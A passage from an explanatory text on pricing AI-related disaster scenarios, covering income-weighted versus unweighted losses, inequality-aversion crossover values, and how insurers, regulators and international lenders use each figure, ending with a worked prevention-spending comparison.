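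Crossover values are more useful than a long table of totals because they let an official see whether the argument over η needs settling. Here, B ranks above C whenever η is greater than 0.75, so officials who accept values between 1 and 2 don't need to agree on an exact value. Their remaining disagreement is about probabilities and locations.

The main objection is that detailed results can look more reliable than they are. Dividing an invented loss among five income groups in fifty countries produces 250 invented numbers. Three broad income groups are probably enough for most AI scenarios until better data exist. An analyst who cannot defend even that division should publish the unweighted total and say that the distribution is unknown.

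### Insurers, regulators and international bodies

An insurer pays claims in dollars, so it needs the unweighted curve for its own policies. It can still use the breakdown by place to see whether one failed cloud service could produce claims in several countries at once.

A regulator needs flat thresholds to decide whether a law covers a company, but it needs weighted benefits and weighted costs to decide which safeguards to require. It should also see the breakdown by country. A regulator responsible only for its own residents may have to count the harm in scenario B as zero, but the breakdown lets the public see that this is because of the law and not because the harm is small.

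An international body that pays for cyber defences or vaccines in many countries has the strongest reason to use weighted losses, with all deaths counted equally. It still needs the unweighted figures for its budget. If scenario B happened, the affected countries would lose $12 billion, and a lender such as the IMF would need to plan its support around that amount. The weighted loss of $60 billion would help the lender decide whether to help these countries before others.

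Decisions about prevention spending also depend on how much the money would reduce each risk. Suppose $500 million could either halve the chance of scenario A or reduce the chance of scenario B by a tenth. With the same 1 percent yearly probabilities and η = 1, spending it on A would prevent $140 million of weighted losses a year, and spending it on B would prevent $60 million. The money should go to A, even though B is the worse disaster. If a cheaper way of protecting payment systems meant that the same sum could cut the chance of B by a quarter, spending it on B would prevent $150 million a year, slightly more than spending it on A.
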